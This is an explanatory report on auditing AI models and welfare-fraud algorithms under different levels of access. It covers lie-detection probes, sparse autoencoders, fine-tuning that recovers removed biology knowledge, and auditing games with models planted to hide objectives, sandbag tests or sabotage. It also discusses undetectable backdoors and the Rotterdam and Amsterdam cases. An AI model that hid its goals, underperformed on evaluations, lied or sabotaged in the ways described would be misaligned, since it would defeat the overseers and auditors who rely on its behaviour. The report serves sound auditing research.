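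To check for this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same character instructions. One probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, both worse than guessing. In another test, the instructions asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the researchers supplied the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because it followed the instructions. The exception had ranked answers the wrong way round in other tests.

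Better training data makes probes more reliable. The researchers trained a new probe on simple true and false statements, along with questions for which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when both kinds of answer followed the same character instructions. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found a similar effect with writing style. Probes that scored above 0.96 on clean tests became unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text, but training on more varied styles brought their average score to about 0.98 on styles they had not seen.

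An auditor still can't be sure they have found every misleading cue. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes had nearly perfect scores on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for such cues, but scored only 0.171 when the true and false answers followed the same character instructions.

An auditor also has to decide what the probe should detect. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the user had asked the model to play a character who believes the answer. They chose this definition because the reader gets the same false information either way. An auditor looking for deliberate deception would need different labels.

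Even a probe with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 replies is a lie, and the probe flags 90 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of honest replies. In 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct.

An auditor who knows the race of a sample of applicants can also use probes on the lender's model. If a probe can predict race from the activations, the model has enough information to treat people differently by race, even though the application form has no field for it. This result doesn't show whether the model uses the information. If the probe fails, that is some evidence that the information is absent, but the model may encode it in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

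### Changing a feature to test its effect

To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, the auditor has to change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes. Knowing what to change is difficult because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, and setting it to zero may affect how the model handles all of them.

Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on a large collection of the model's activations. It converts each list of activations a into a longer list f, in which most of the entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

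f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Each entry, together with its direction, is called a "feature". Unlike a probe, the autoencoder needs no labels, so it may reveal features the auditor would not have thought to look for.

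A person still has to work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Suppose one feature in the lender's model is strongest for applicants from a few poor postcodes. The auditor can test its role by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations of the refused applicant, whose logit was 0.28, and running the rest of the model as usual. If her logit rises to 0.55, her score goes from 0.57 to 0.63, above the lender's threshold of 0.60. The feature was therefore necessary for her refusal, at least within this model. The auditor should repeat the test on other applicants, and subtract random vectors of the same size to check that they don't have the same effect.

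This is better evidence than a probe's prediction, but the interpretation is still open to doubt. The feature may respond to something other than poverty that those postcodes share. The autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the part it misses may also affect the decision. A model may react strangely to altered activations that no real application would produce. If removing a feature changes nothing, the model may have the same information elsewhere.

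Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that understanding a model's internal computations could provide evidence that certain failures do not exist, which queries alone cannot provide. They cited sparse autoencoders as an attempt to make this possible for large language models, but said that scaling up thorough analysis was still an open challenge.

### Training the model further to reveal hidden abilities

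Developers often train a language model to refuse dangerous requests or to perform badly on a dangerous subject. Queries can show that the model no longer gives the answers, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. An auditor who can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) can check whether the ability comes back.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared "tampering" attacks, which alter a model's weights or activations, with attacks that change only its input. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and applied eight methods designed to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Using several versions of each method, they produced 65 models, then tested them with five input-based attacks and six tampering attacks.

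The original model correctly answered 70 per cent of the questions in a multiple-choice test on the subject. The best version from each of the eight removal methods scored between 24 and 32 per cent, close to what guessing would produce. After the most effective input-based attack, none scored above 39 per cent, so a black-box auditor might have concluded that the removal had largely worked. After the most effective tampering attack, seven of the eight scored between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth reached only 36 per cent, but it had also lost much of its general ability and often struggled to write fluently.

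The researchers used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples to recover the knowledge, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so an auditor should ideally fine-tune a model that never had the knowledge on the same examples and compare the results. But such a quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the model.

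Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning attacks with input-based attacks on 65 models. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input-based attack on 64 of them. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran its own input-based attack, which most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. These results matter most for models with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune. They may also be useful for closed models, because nobody can try every possible prompt. An auditor could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a clever user might get out of a model, although it will sometimes overstate the danger. All 65 models came from the same 8-billion-weight original, and Che and colleagues say that other models may behave differently.

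Fine-tuning may also help auditors assess models that underperform when they detect that they are being tested. A developer can let outsiders fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, as OpenAI did when it offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 as a service.

### Explaining one decision

A refused applicant may ask why the lender turned her down. The usual answer is a feature attribution, which lists how much each of her details raised or lowered her score. ("Feature" here means an input such as income, not a direction in the activations.) To compute it, the auditor chooses a reference applicant and works out how much each difference between the two applicants contributes to the difference in their scores.

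The choice of reference applicant can change whether a feature appears to help or hurt an applicant. The linear model from earlier has score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, and the applicant is at (1, 1). Compared with a reference at (0, 0), her income adds 3 points and her years in work add 4. Compared with a reference at (2, 0), someone with a higher income and no work history, her income subtracts 3 points and her years in work still add 4. Both calculations are correct, so the lender could present her income as either a point in her favour or the reason for her refusal.

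For a neural network, auditors commonly average the gradient along a straight line between a reference applicant and the real one. This method uses the model's actual weights, so it avoids some of the guesswork in black-box explanations, but the result still depends on which reference applicant they choose.

Details can also matter in combination. Suppose a lender approves only people who have a permanent job and no missed payments, and an applicant fails both conditions. Correcting either one alone would not get her the loan, so a method that changes one detail at a time would give both zero importance, even though they are the only reasons for the refusal.

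An attribution doesn't reveal whether a detail such as a person's postcode is a proxy for race. A model's owner may also have reasons to prefer a flattering explanation. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that people can exploit black-box explanation methods to produce misleading accounts of harmful decisions. They also quote a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output. An attribution can meet that standard only if the auditor states the comparison behind it and checks the result by changing the details it identifies.

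### Models simple enough to read in full

Some models need none of these methods. A scorecard, a type of model that lenders have used for decades, gives points for each of a few details and approves anyone whose total is high enough. This one approves at 50 points:

| Detail | Points |
|---|---|
| Income | Under 20,000: 0; 20,000 to 39,999: 15; 40,000 or more: 30 |
| Years in current job | Under 2: 0; 2 to 5: 10; over 5: 20 |
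| Missed payments in the past two years | Two or more: 0; one: 10; none: 30 |

An applicant who earns 39,000, has been in her job for a year and has never missed a payment gets 15 + 0 + 30 = 45 points, so the lender refuses her. Anyone can see that 1,000 more in income or another year in the job would have been enough. An auditor can list all 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations, nine of which lead to approval. People with two or more missed payments get a loan only if they earn at least 40,000 and have been in the same job for more than five years.

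A small decision tree works in a similar way. It consists of a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through them is a complete rule. If each applicant faces at most three questions, the tree has at most eight paths, so an auditor can read every one.

This becomes impractical as the model grows. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million paths. Many lenders and other organisations add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, so an auditor who reads one tree learns little about the final decision. A linear formula with 1,000 inputs is also hard to follow, especially if many of them are closely related. The inputs themselves must also be understandable. If a scorecard gives points for a "risk rating" from another company's neural network, the auditor can read the scorecard but not the most important part of the decision.

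Reading the whole model also doesn't show how it affects different groups. The scorecard above gives fewer points to people who have recently changed jobs, but whether that disadvantages women returning from maternity leave depends on who applies.

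## Do auditors with more access find more?

To compare levels of access fairly, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they usually plant the faults themselves. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way. A second group, without knowing what the first did, tries to find the fault with a limited set of tools. In these experiments, extra access sometimes helped auditors find faults they would otherwise have missed, but it also led some to suspect models that had nothing wrong with them.

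### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. When developers train a chatbot, a second model called a reward model scores its replies, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score well. Reward models make systematic errors, so some replies score higher than they deserve. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit these errors and not to reveal that it did so.

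Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes their success largely to samples of the training data and adds that the team without the data failed. Goyal and colleagues describe the result as a contrast between access to the weights and training data and query-only access.

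These descriptions are compatible, because the losing team had neither the weights nor the data. So the experiment can't show how much the weights contributed. A team can search training data for suspicious patterns without understanding anything about the model's internals. Only one team worked without the extra access, so its failure could also be due to less skill or worse luck.

### Trading access for data and computing power

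Goyal and colleagues wanted to measure how much each resource contributed on its own, which would take far more audits than people could carry out. So they replaced the human auditors with probes, small networks trained to do the audit, and repeated each audit with different resources.

The method starts with an audit task and a measure of success, such as the average error in an estimated gap. The researchers then train a probe using only what an auditor with given resources would have. They vary three resources:

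- access, ℓ, which starts with the model's output, then adds the logit or word probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one, from the output back towards the input
- data, n, the number of queries or transcripts
- computing power, p, the number of adjustable weights in the probe.

P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score achieved with each combination. Combinations with the same score form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve includes both a combination with little access and a lot of data and one with a lot of access and little data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If adding access never leads to a curve with a better score, access doesn't help with that task.

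The highest level of access in this experiment is less than white-box access in the usual sense. The probe receives the activations for each query, but it can't run the model, alter it or train it further. The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since someone might design a better probe.

### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the probe estimated the difference between two groups' average predictions. For this task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, each with five inputs and three hidden layers. To get a wide range of differences, they rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries to a classifier, half from each group, and the classifier's answers.

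More access reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates.

Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. This result suggests that a regulator would learn more from a bigger sample of applications than from the activations of the lender's model. Scores may still be worth asking for, since *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* found that they roughly halved the number of cases an auditor needed.

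A real auditor would probably need more data than the probes did. The researchers had trained the probes on 1,155 other classifiers with known gaps, and nobody has a collection like that for lenders. An auditor who only compares approval rates, with 50 applicants in each group, would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points for the lender in the earlier sampling example.

### Manipulated answers

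The second task was to catch a developer that sometimes returned the model's response to a different application. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a logit of −0.8 and refuses her. The dishonest lender finds the most similar applicant with a logit of about +0.8 and reports his approval as hers. The probe had to classify each response as genuine or not.

With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, the same as guessing, however much data or computing power it had. "Approved" is a plausible answer for almost any applicant, and only someone who already knows the model can tell that it is wrong for this one. Adding access to the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. Together, these gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is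 better than guessing, but an auditor using the probe would still make many mistakes.

The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and may retain details of the application that the lender actually used, while later layers keep mainly what the model needs for its decision. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, but larger probes rarely helped.

Black-box auditors may still be able to catch this kind of cheating, despite the score of 0.50. The probe judged one response at a time, so it couldn't compare answers. An auditor who submitted hundreds of similar applications might notice that the answers contradicted each other. An auditor with the weights could run the application through the model and compare the result with the lender's answer, as long as the weights were the ones in use. Goyal and colleagues didn't test either approach. They point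 out that a developer could also fake the activations, although faking several layers convincingly is harder than changing a yes to a no.

### Lies by language models

The third task used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asked it whether a statement was true. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

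| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 to the score on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer who fears exposing the whole model could offer only that layer, and the auditor would lose little. But the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the text alone, and they kept improving with deeper layers only on Mistral. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

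The comparison also somewhat understates what text-only auditing can do. The probe received each question and reply as compressed word counts, which lose the order of the words. A human reader, or a language model with a reference book, could check whether the statement was true without using activations. Access to hidden layers should help more with claims that an auditor can't check independently.

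The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With full access and all the data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In one new setting, a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. There the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing, and probes with access to hidden layers did slightly worse than those that used only word probabilities. Collecting more transcripts also lowered the scores on new kinds of lie, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average for probes that could see hidden layers.

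Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned to detect traces left in the activations by the instruction to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same weakness when they used identical instructions for true and false answers. An auditor with more access has more ways to fit the examples at hand, including ways that fail on other examples. The high scores on familiar lies are therefore poor evidence that a lie detector will work on a deployed model, whose lies, if any, will probably have different causes.

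### An automated investigator with different tools

A probe tests for something chosen in advance, so an auditor looking for an unknown fault first has to guess what it might be. To test this kind of search, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that only appears to solve a problem.

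The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions directly.

The auditor was a language model agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) that could question the target and use tools on its own initiative. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

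The best tools needed no access to activations. One had the target continue raw text instead of replying as an assistant. Offering this tool to the agent made no difference, because the agent never used it in two-thirds of runs. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when a helper model wrote many varied openings, ran them all and gave the agent the results. With the same kind of help, success rose to 53.2 per cent with a tool that had the target write the user's next message, and to 51.6 per cent with one that set the first words of the target's reply.

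White-box tools did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

- On models trained on documents with the milder method, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent.
- On models trained on conversations with the milder method, they made almost no difference.
- On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered success by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations.

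One white-box tool did more harm than good, lowering the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent. It changed the target's activations in a direction that the researchers associated with honesty. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

In other cases, the tool found relevant evidence but the agent failed to use it. When the agent audited a model that faked its solutions to programming-contest problems, sparse autoencoders pointed to the format of those problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. But on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the tools that needed no activations led to success in 15 of 16 runs each.

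These results are weaker evidence against white-box access than they may seem. Raw-text continuation worked best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80 per cent, probably because those models had learned to write documents about their own behaviour. A model whose fault arose by accident would not have been trained on such documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations using the stronger method, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

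"Black-box" access here also includes writing the start of the model's reply and removing the conversation format. A standard chat window doesn't allow either, so an outside auditor would have to ask for these options. The benchmark also can't measure how often each tool would produce false alarms on sound models, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent wasn't penalised for wrong guesses.

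### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute that did include sound models, alongside models that hide their abilities in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A sandbagging model could pass a test for dangerous abilities and reach the public with too few safeguards.

One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability unless the input contained a secret password. The first, Cedar, was a large model trained to imitate the answers of a much smaller one, including its mistakes. The second, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. The other three performed at full ability, but the team gave two of them odd behaviors, such as switching languages or using double negatives, to arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models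 were underperforming and on which tests.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models on a few correct examples. The table gives their estimates of the chance that each model was underperforming.

| Model | Actually underperforming? | First phase | Second phase |
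|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they said only Cedar was fit to deploy. Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were more suspicious of its results on a reasoning test, where it was doing its best, than of its results on the hacking exercises. The auditors may also have exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required high estimates for guilty models and low ones for innocent models.

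The auditors had based most of their first verdicts on reading answers and trying prompts. They expected a model that was holding back to improve more than an honest one when they changed the prompt, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did. They also mistook ordinary weakness for holding back. Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, and the auditors already had the original model for comparison. They expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be more capable, and found it suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

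The white-box evidence was better but harder to interpret. Probes trained to detect deception gave clearly raised scores on many tests only for Cedar, and the auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had relied on this pattern. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives used by Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores were raised because the auditors had compared its test answers with too small a set of ordinary conversations. Oak's scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had the password. The auditors could not tell which of these signals to trust, and they largely ignored Cedar's raised scores, which were the correct signal.

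Training gave the clearest evidence. When the auditors trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its scores rose sharply on several tests, which suggested that it already had the ability. But honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, one of the honest models, gained 10 points on a test of difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have been enough to expose it.

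The main game had one auditing team and two underperforming models, too few to give reliable detection rates. The second phase gave the auditors more time as well as more access, although they spent most of the extra time on the new method. The people who prepared the models designed them to fool the auditors, which may make them harder to catch than models that learned to underperform by accident.

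When a model makes no effort to hide sabotage, auditors can sometimes detect it from behaviour alone. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic on five models, three of which were trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher with two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly.

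The agent's summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but its summaries hid these in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder problems. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. More access to the model would not have solved this problem, because the agent already had the evidence and needed someone to read it.

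### How much access does a claim need?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. According to Goyal and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues, among others, hold that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. These experiments support the second view for individual claims. An auditor can measure the lender's approval gap well using only queries, and gains more from a larger sample than from access to the model's activations.

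But such a measurement also requires the lender's answers to be genuine, and in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, predictions alone did not reveal substitution. Many audits that look suitable for black-box methods will therefore need further access or another way to confirm that the answers are genuine. Casper and colleagues' conclusion is more persuasive for a whole audit than for each measurement in it.

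AuditBench's finding that the best tools didn't use activations is a poor reason for a developer to refuse white-box access, because it reflects the value of today's tools rather than the value of access. An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool, so extra access does harm only when it takes up time or the auditor misreads the results. Both problems occurred in these experiments. They are good reasons to give auditors more time and to test tools on sound models first, but weaker reasons to withhold access, particularly from auditors who need to know what someone could get a model to do. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks recovered knowledge that input-based attacks had missed, and training also exposed Cedar.

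Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules for audits specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. A law that gave an auditor the activations of the lender's model but only 100 applications would do little to improve an estimate of the approval gap. A law that allowed a million queries but no way to check the answers would leave the auditor open to deception. Their experiments are too narrow to show how much of each to require, since most of the models they audited were tiny classifiers trained on artificial data, and probes that couldn't choose their own questions stood in for auditors.

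Even auditors with complete access to a model cannot always rule out a hidden fault. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some training methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a fault that no feasible test would find, even with the full weights and training data.

This doesn't apply to every way of planting a fault. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the training process can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, an auditor with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can learn it too. However, the proof concerns working out the rule, not discovering that a fault exists. It assumes that the auditor already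 has inputs known to set off the fault, which an auditor who suspects nothing would not have.

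## What do training data, documents and staff add?

The weights of the lender's model determine every score it gives, but an auditor can't learn from them how the engineers chose the training records or what loan officers do with a score. To find out, the auditor needs to see the training records and the lender's documents and logs, and to talk to its staff. This outside-the-box evidence has errors and gaps, and the lender usually decides how much of it the auditor gets.

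### Questions the weights cannot answer

An auditor would have to find the definition of the label (the outcome that the model learns to predict) in the lender's documents. The lender trained its model on whether past borrowers repaid. Suppose it counted a loan as repaid if no payment was more than 90 days late in the first year. A borrower who defaulted in month fourteen would then count as having repaid. The model would estimate the chance of getting through the first year without such a late payment, while the lender's managers would read the score as the chance of full repayment.

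The records also leave out everyone the lender refused, because nobody knows whether those people would have repaid. If loan officers used to turn down nearly all applicants from one district, the model had few examples from it, and its scores for applicants there are less reliable. An auditor with the training data can find such gaps by counting the records for each district.

The lender's managers may have set the threshold of 0.60 to keep losses within a budget, or they may have tried several thresholds and picked the one with the smallest gap in approval rates. An auditor would need to read the minutes or ask the managers.

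Internal test results can mislead if the auditor sees only some of them. Suppose the model breaks the lender's own fairness limit, but a small test has a 20 per cent chance of missing the problem. If the engineers run five such tests on separate samples, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The lender could then show the auditor only a passing result, without falsifying anything.

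Staff may also use the score differently than the lender's policy requires. If loan officers are supposed to review every refusal close to the threshold, an auditor can check the decision logs to see how often they disagreed with the model and how long they took on each case. An officer who confirms 500 refusals in a row, taking ten seconds over each, probably isn't reviewing them.

### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

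From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an investigation of the model in March 2023. The investigation was part of a project in which Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries.

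Rotterdam gave journalists the material in stages over nearly two years, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. It first sent the code that trained the model, a list of the inputs and their importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It later sent the trained model file. By then the city faced a possible court case, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a *WIRED* story republished by the Pulitzer Center. The journalists contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam agreed to share its code.

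Rotterdam refused to disclose the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent a web page with charts summarising each input. The journalists found the real records in the page's source code, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the records by mistake and asked the journalists to delete them. After taking legal advice, the journalists kept them until publication. Without the city's mistake, they would have had to construct all their test cases from the charts.

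### Running people through the model

The model combined 315 inputs in 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, to produce a risk score between 0 and 1. The city treated the 10 per cent of people with the highest scores as high risk. To test the effect of an input, Braun and colleagues ran a matched-pair audit with thousands of pairs. They scored two copies of the data that differed only in that input, for example one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman.

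They compared the results with the scores of real men and women in the data. Women scored about 0.01 higher on average, but changing only a person's sex made a difference of almost 0.02, so other characteristics must have partly offset the effect. With only sex changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but giving everyone one child produced a ratio of only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents shared. Language had a larger effect, and the same people were 2.22 times as likely to be high risk with poor Dutch as with good Dutch.

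The journalists also invented profiles of individuals, including "Sara", a single mother who struggles to pay her bills. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his details step by step. The ranking covered 30,000 people, with higher numbers meaning higher risk, and those ranked above about 27,000 were likely to be investigated.

| Change | Places moved | New position |
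|---|---|---|
| Typical man, aged 30 | – | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Rotterdam did not supply everyone's scores, so the journalists estimated these positions by simulating 30,000 scores from the mean and spread the city gave them. The size of each step may depend on the order of the changes, because in this model having children affects men's and women's scores differently.

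### What Rotterdam's data and documents revealed

An auditor could have run all these tests with the model file and some realistic cases. The documents explained what the inputs meant. Fifty-four inputs were caseworkers' judgements on matters such as a person's appearance or attitude. One field for general comments became a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if not, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed into a risk score. In the field for a person's language, half the records had the code 0, and the city did not know what that meant.

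The label combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes on forms, so the model learned to find people who resembled either group. Some people were in the training data because of anonymous tips or because the city had checked a whole category, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the 12,707 people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent of a random sample of recipients. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was still the most important input, and being young raised the score.

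According to internal documents, the model was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If this means that investigations found a breach 50 per cent more often, the rate would rise from 21 to about 32 per cent, and about two-thirds of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, looked at the city's accuracy curve and called the model "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's own figure supports.

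Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups more often than others. An auditor who read only the code might have assumed that someone ran the test, but the handbook did not mention it and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Officials said they had run similar tests, found that some groups were overrepresented, and removed some of the inputs. They continued to use the model until 2021, the same year a city councillor publicly said it had no bias.

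The journalists could show that the model flagged young people and mothers more often. They could not show whether investigators found more breaches in these groups, or whether the model made more mistakes about them, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of past investigations.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that an auditor might have anticipated some of these problems from the list of inputs alone. The list would have been enough to question the use of language skills, but not to show how much they mattered or that a person's sex had a larger effect than the average scores suggested.

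### How Rotterdam used the scores

Around 1,000 people a year were investigated because of their scores, out of up to 6,000 investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said that staff always assessed the people the model flagged and made the final decision about their benefits. But the investigation itself could be a hardship. Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill 61-year-old, had to explain a €150 birthday gift from her brother. Her case took more than five months and found no wrongdoing.

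A high score did not necessarily cause an investigation. A man the story calls Oran fought a fraud accusation in court for three years and won. The records he obtained showed that his risk score was in the top 15 per cent, but the city had investigated him as part of a check on single men. An auditor who knew only his score and that he was investigated could easily have blamed the model.

In 2021, Rotterdam's own Court of Audit warned of probable bias and criticised the city for not checking whether its algorithms worked better than the methods they replaced. The city then stopped using the model, in February 2022 according to the entry *reexamining benefit recipients* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. That was before the journalists received the model file, although some later accounts credit them with ending its use in 2023. In 2023, the city was selecting people at random and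 told councillors that it had paused work on a replacement.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and sent those above 0.56 to investigators. None of its 15 inputs was age, sex or nationality, and it was a type of model designed to be easy to explain. The city shared several versions of the model with journalists, who reported on the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published by *MIT Technology Review*.

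Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
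| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures favour Dutch applicants and the fourth favours everyone else. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An auditor with the model and a set of applications could calculate only the first measure. The other three depend on whether each application really needed investigating, and the city admitted that its staff judged this somewhat subjectively.

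To reduce the bias, the city changed the weight of each past case in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the journalists asked for figures the city had not examined and found that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown.

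In mid-2023, the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the bias.

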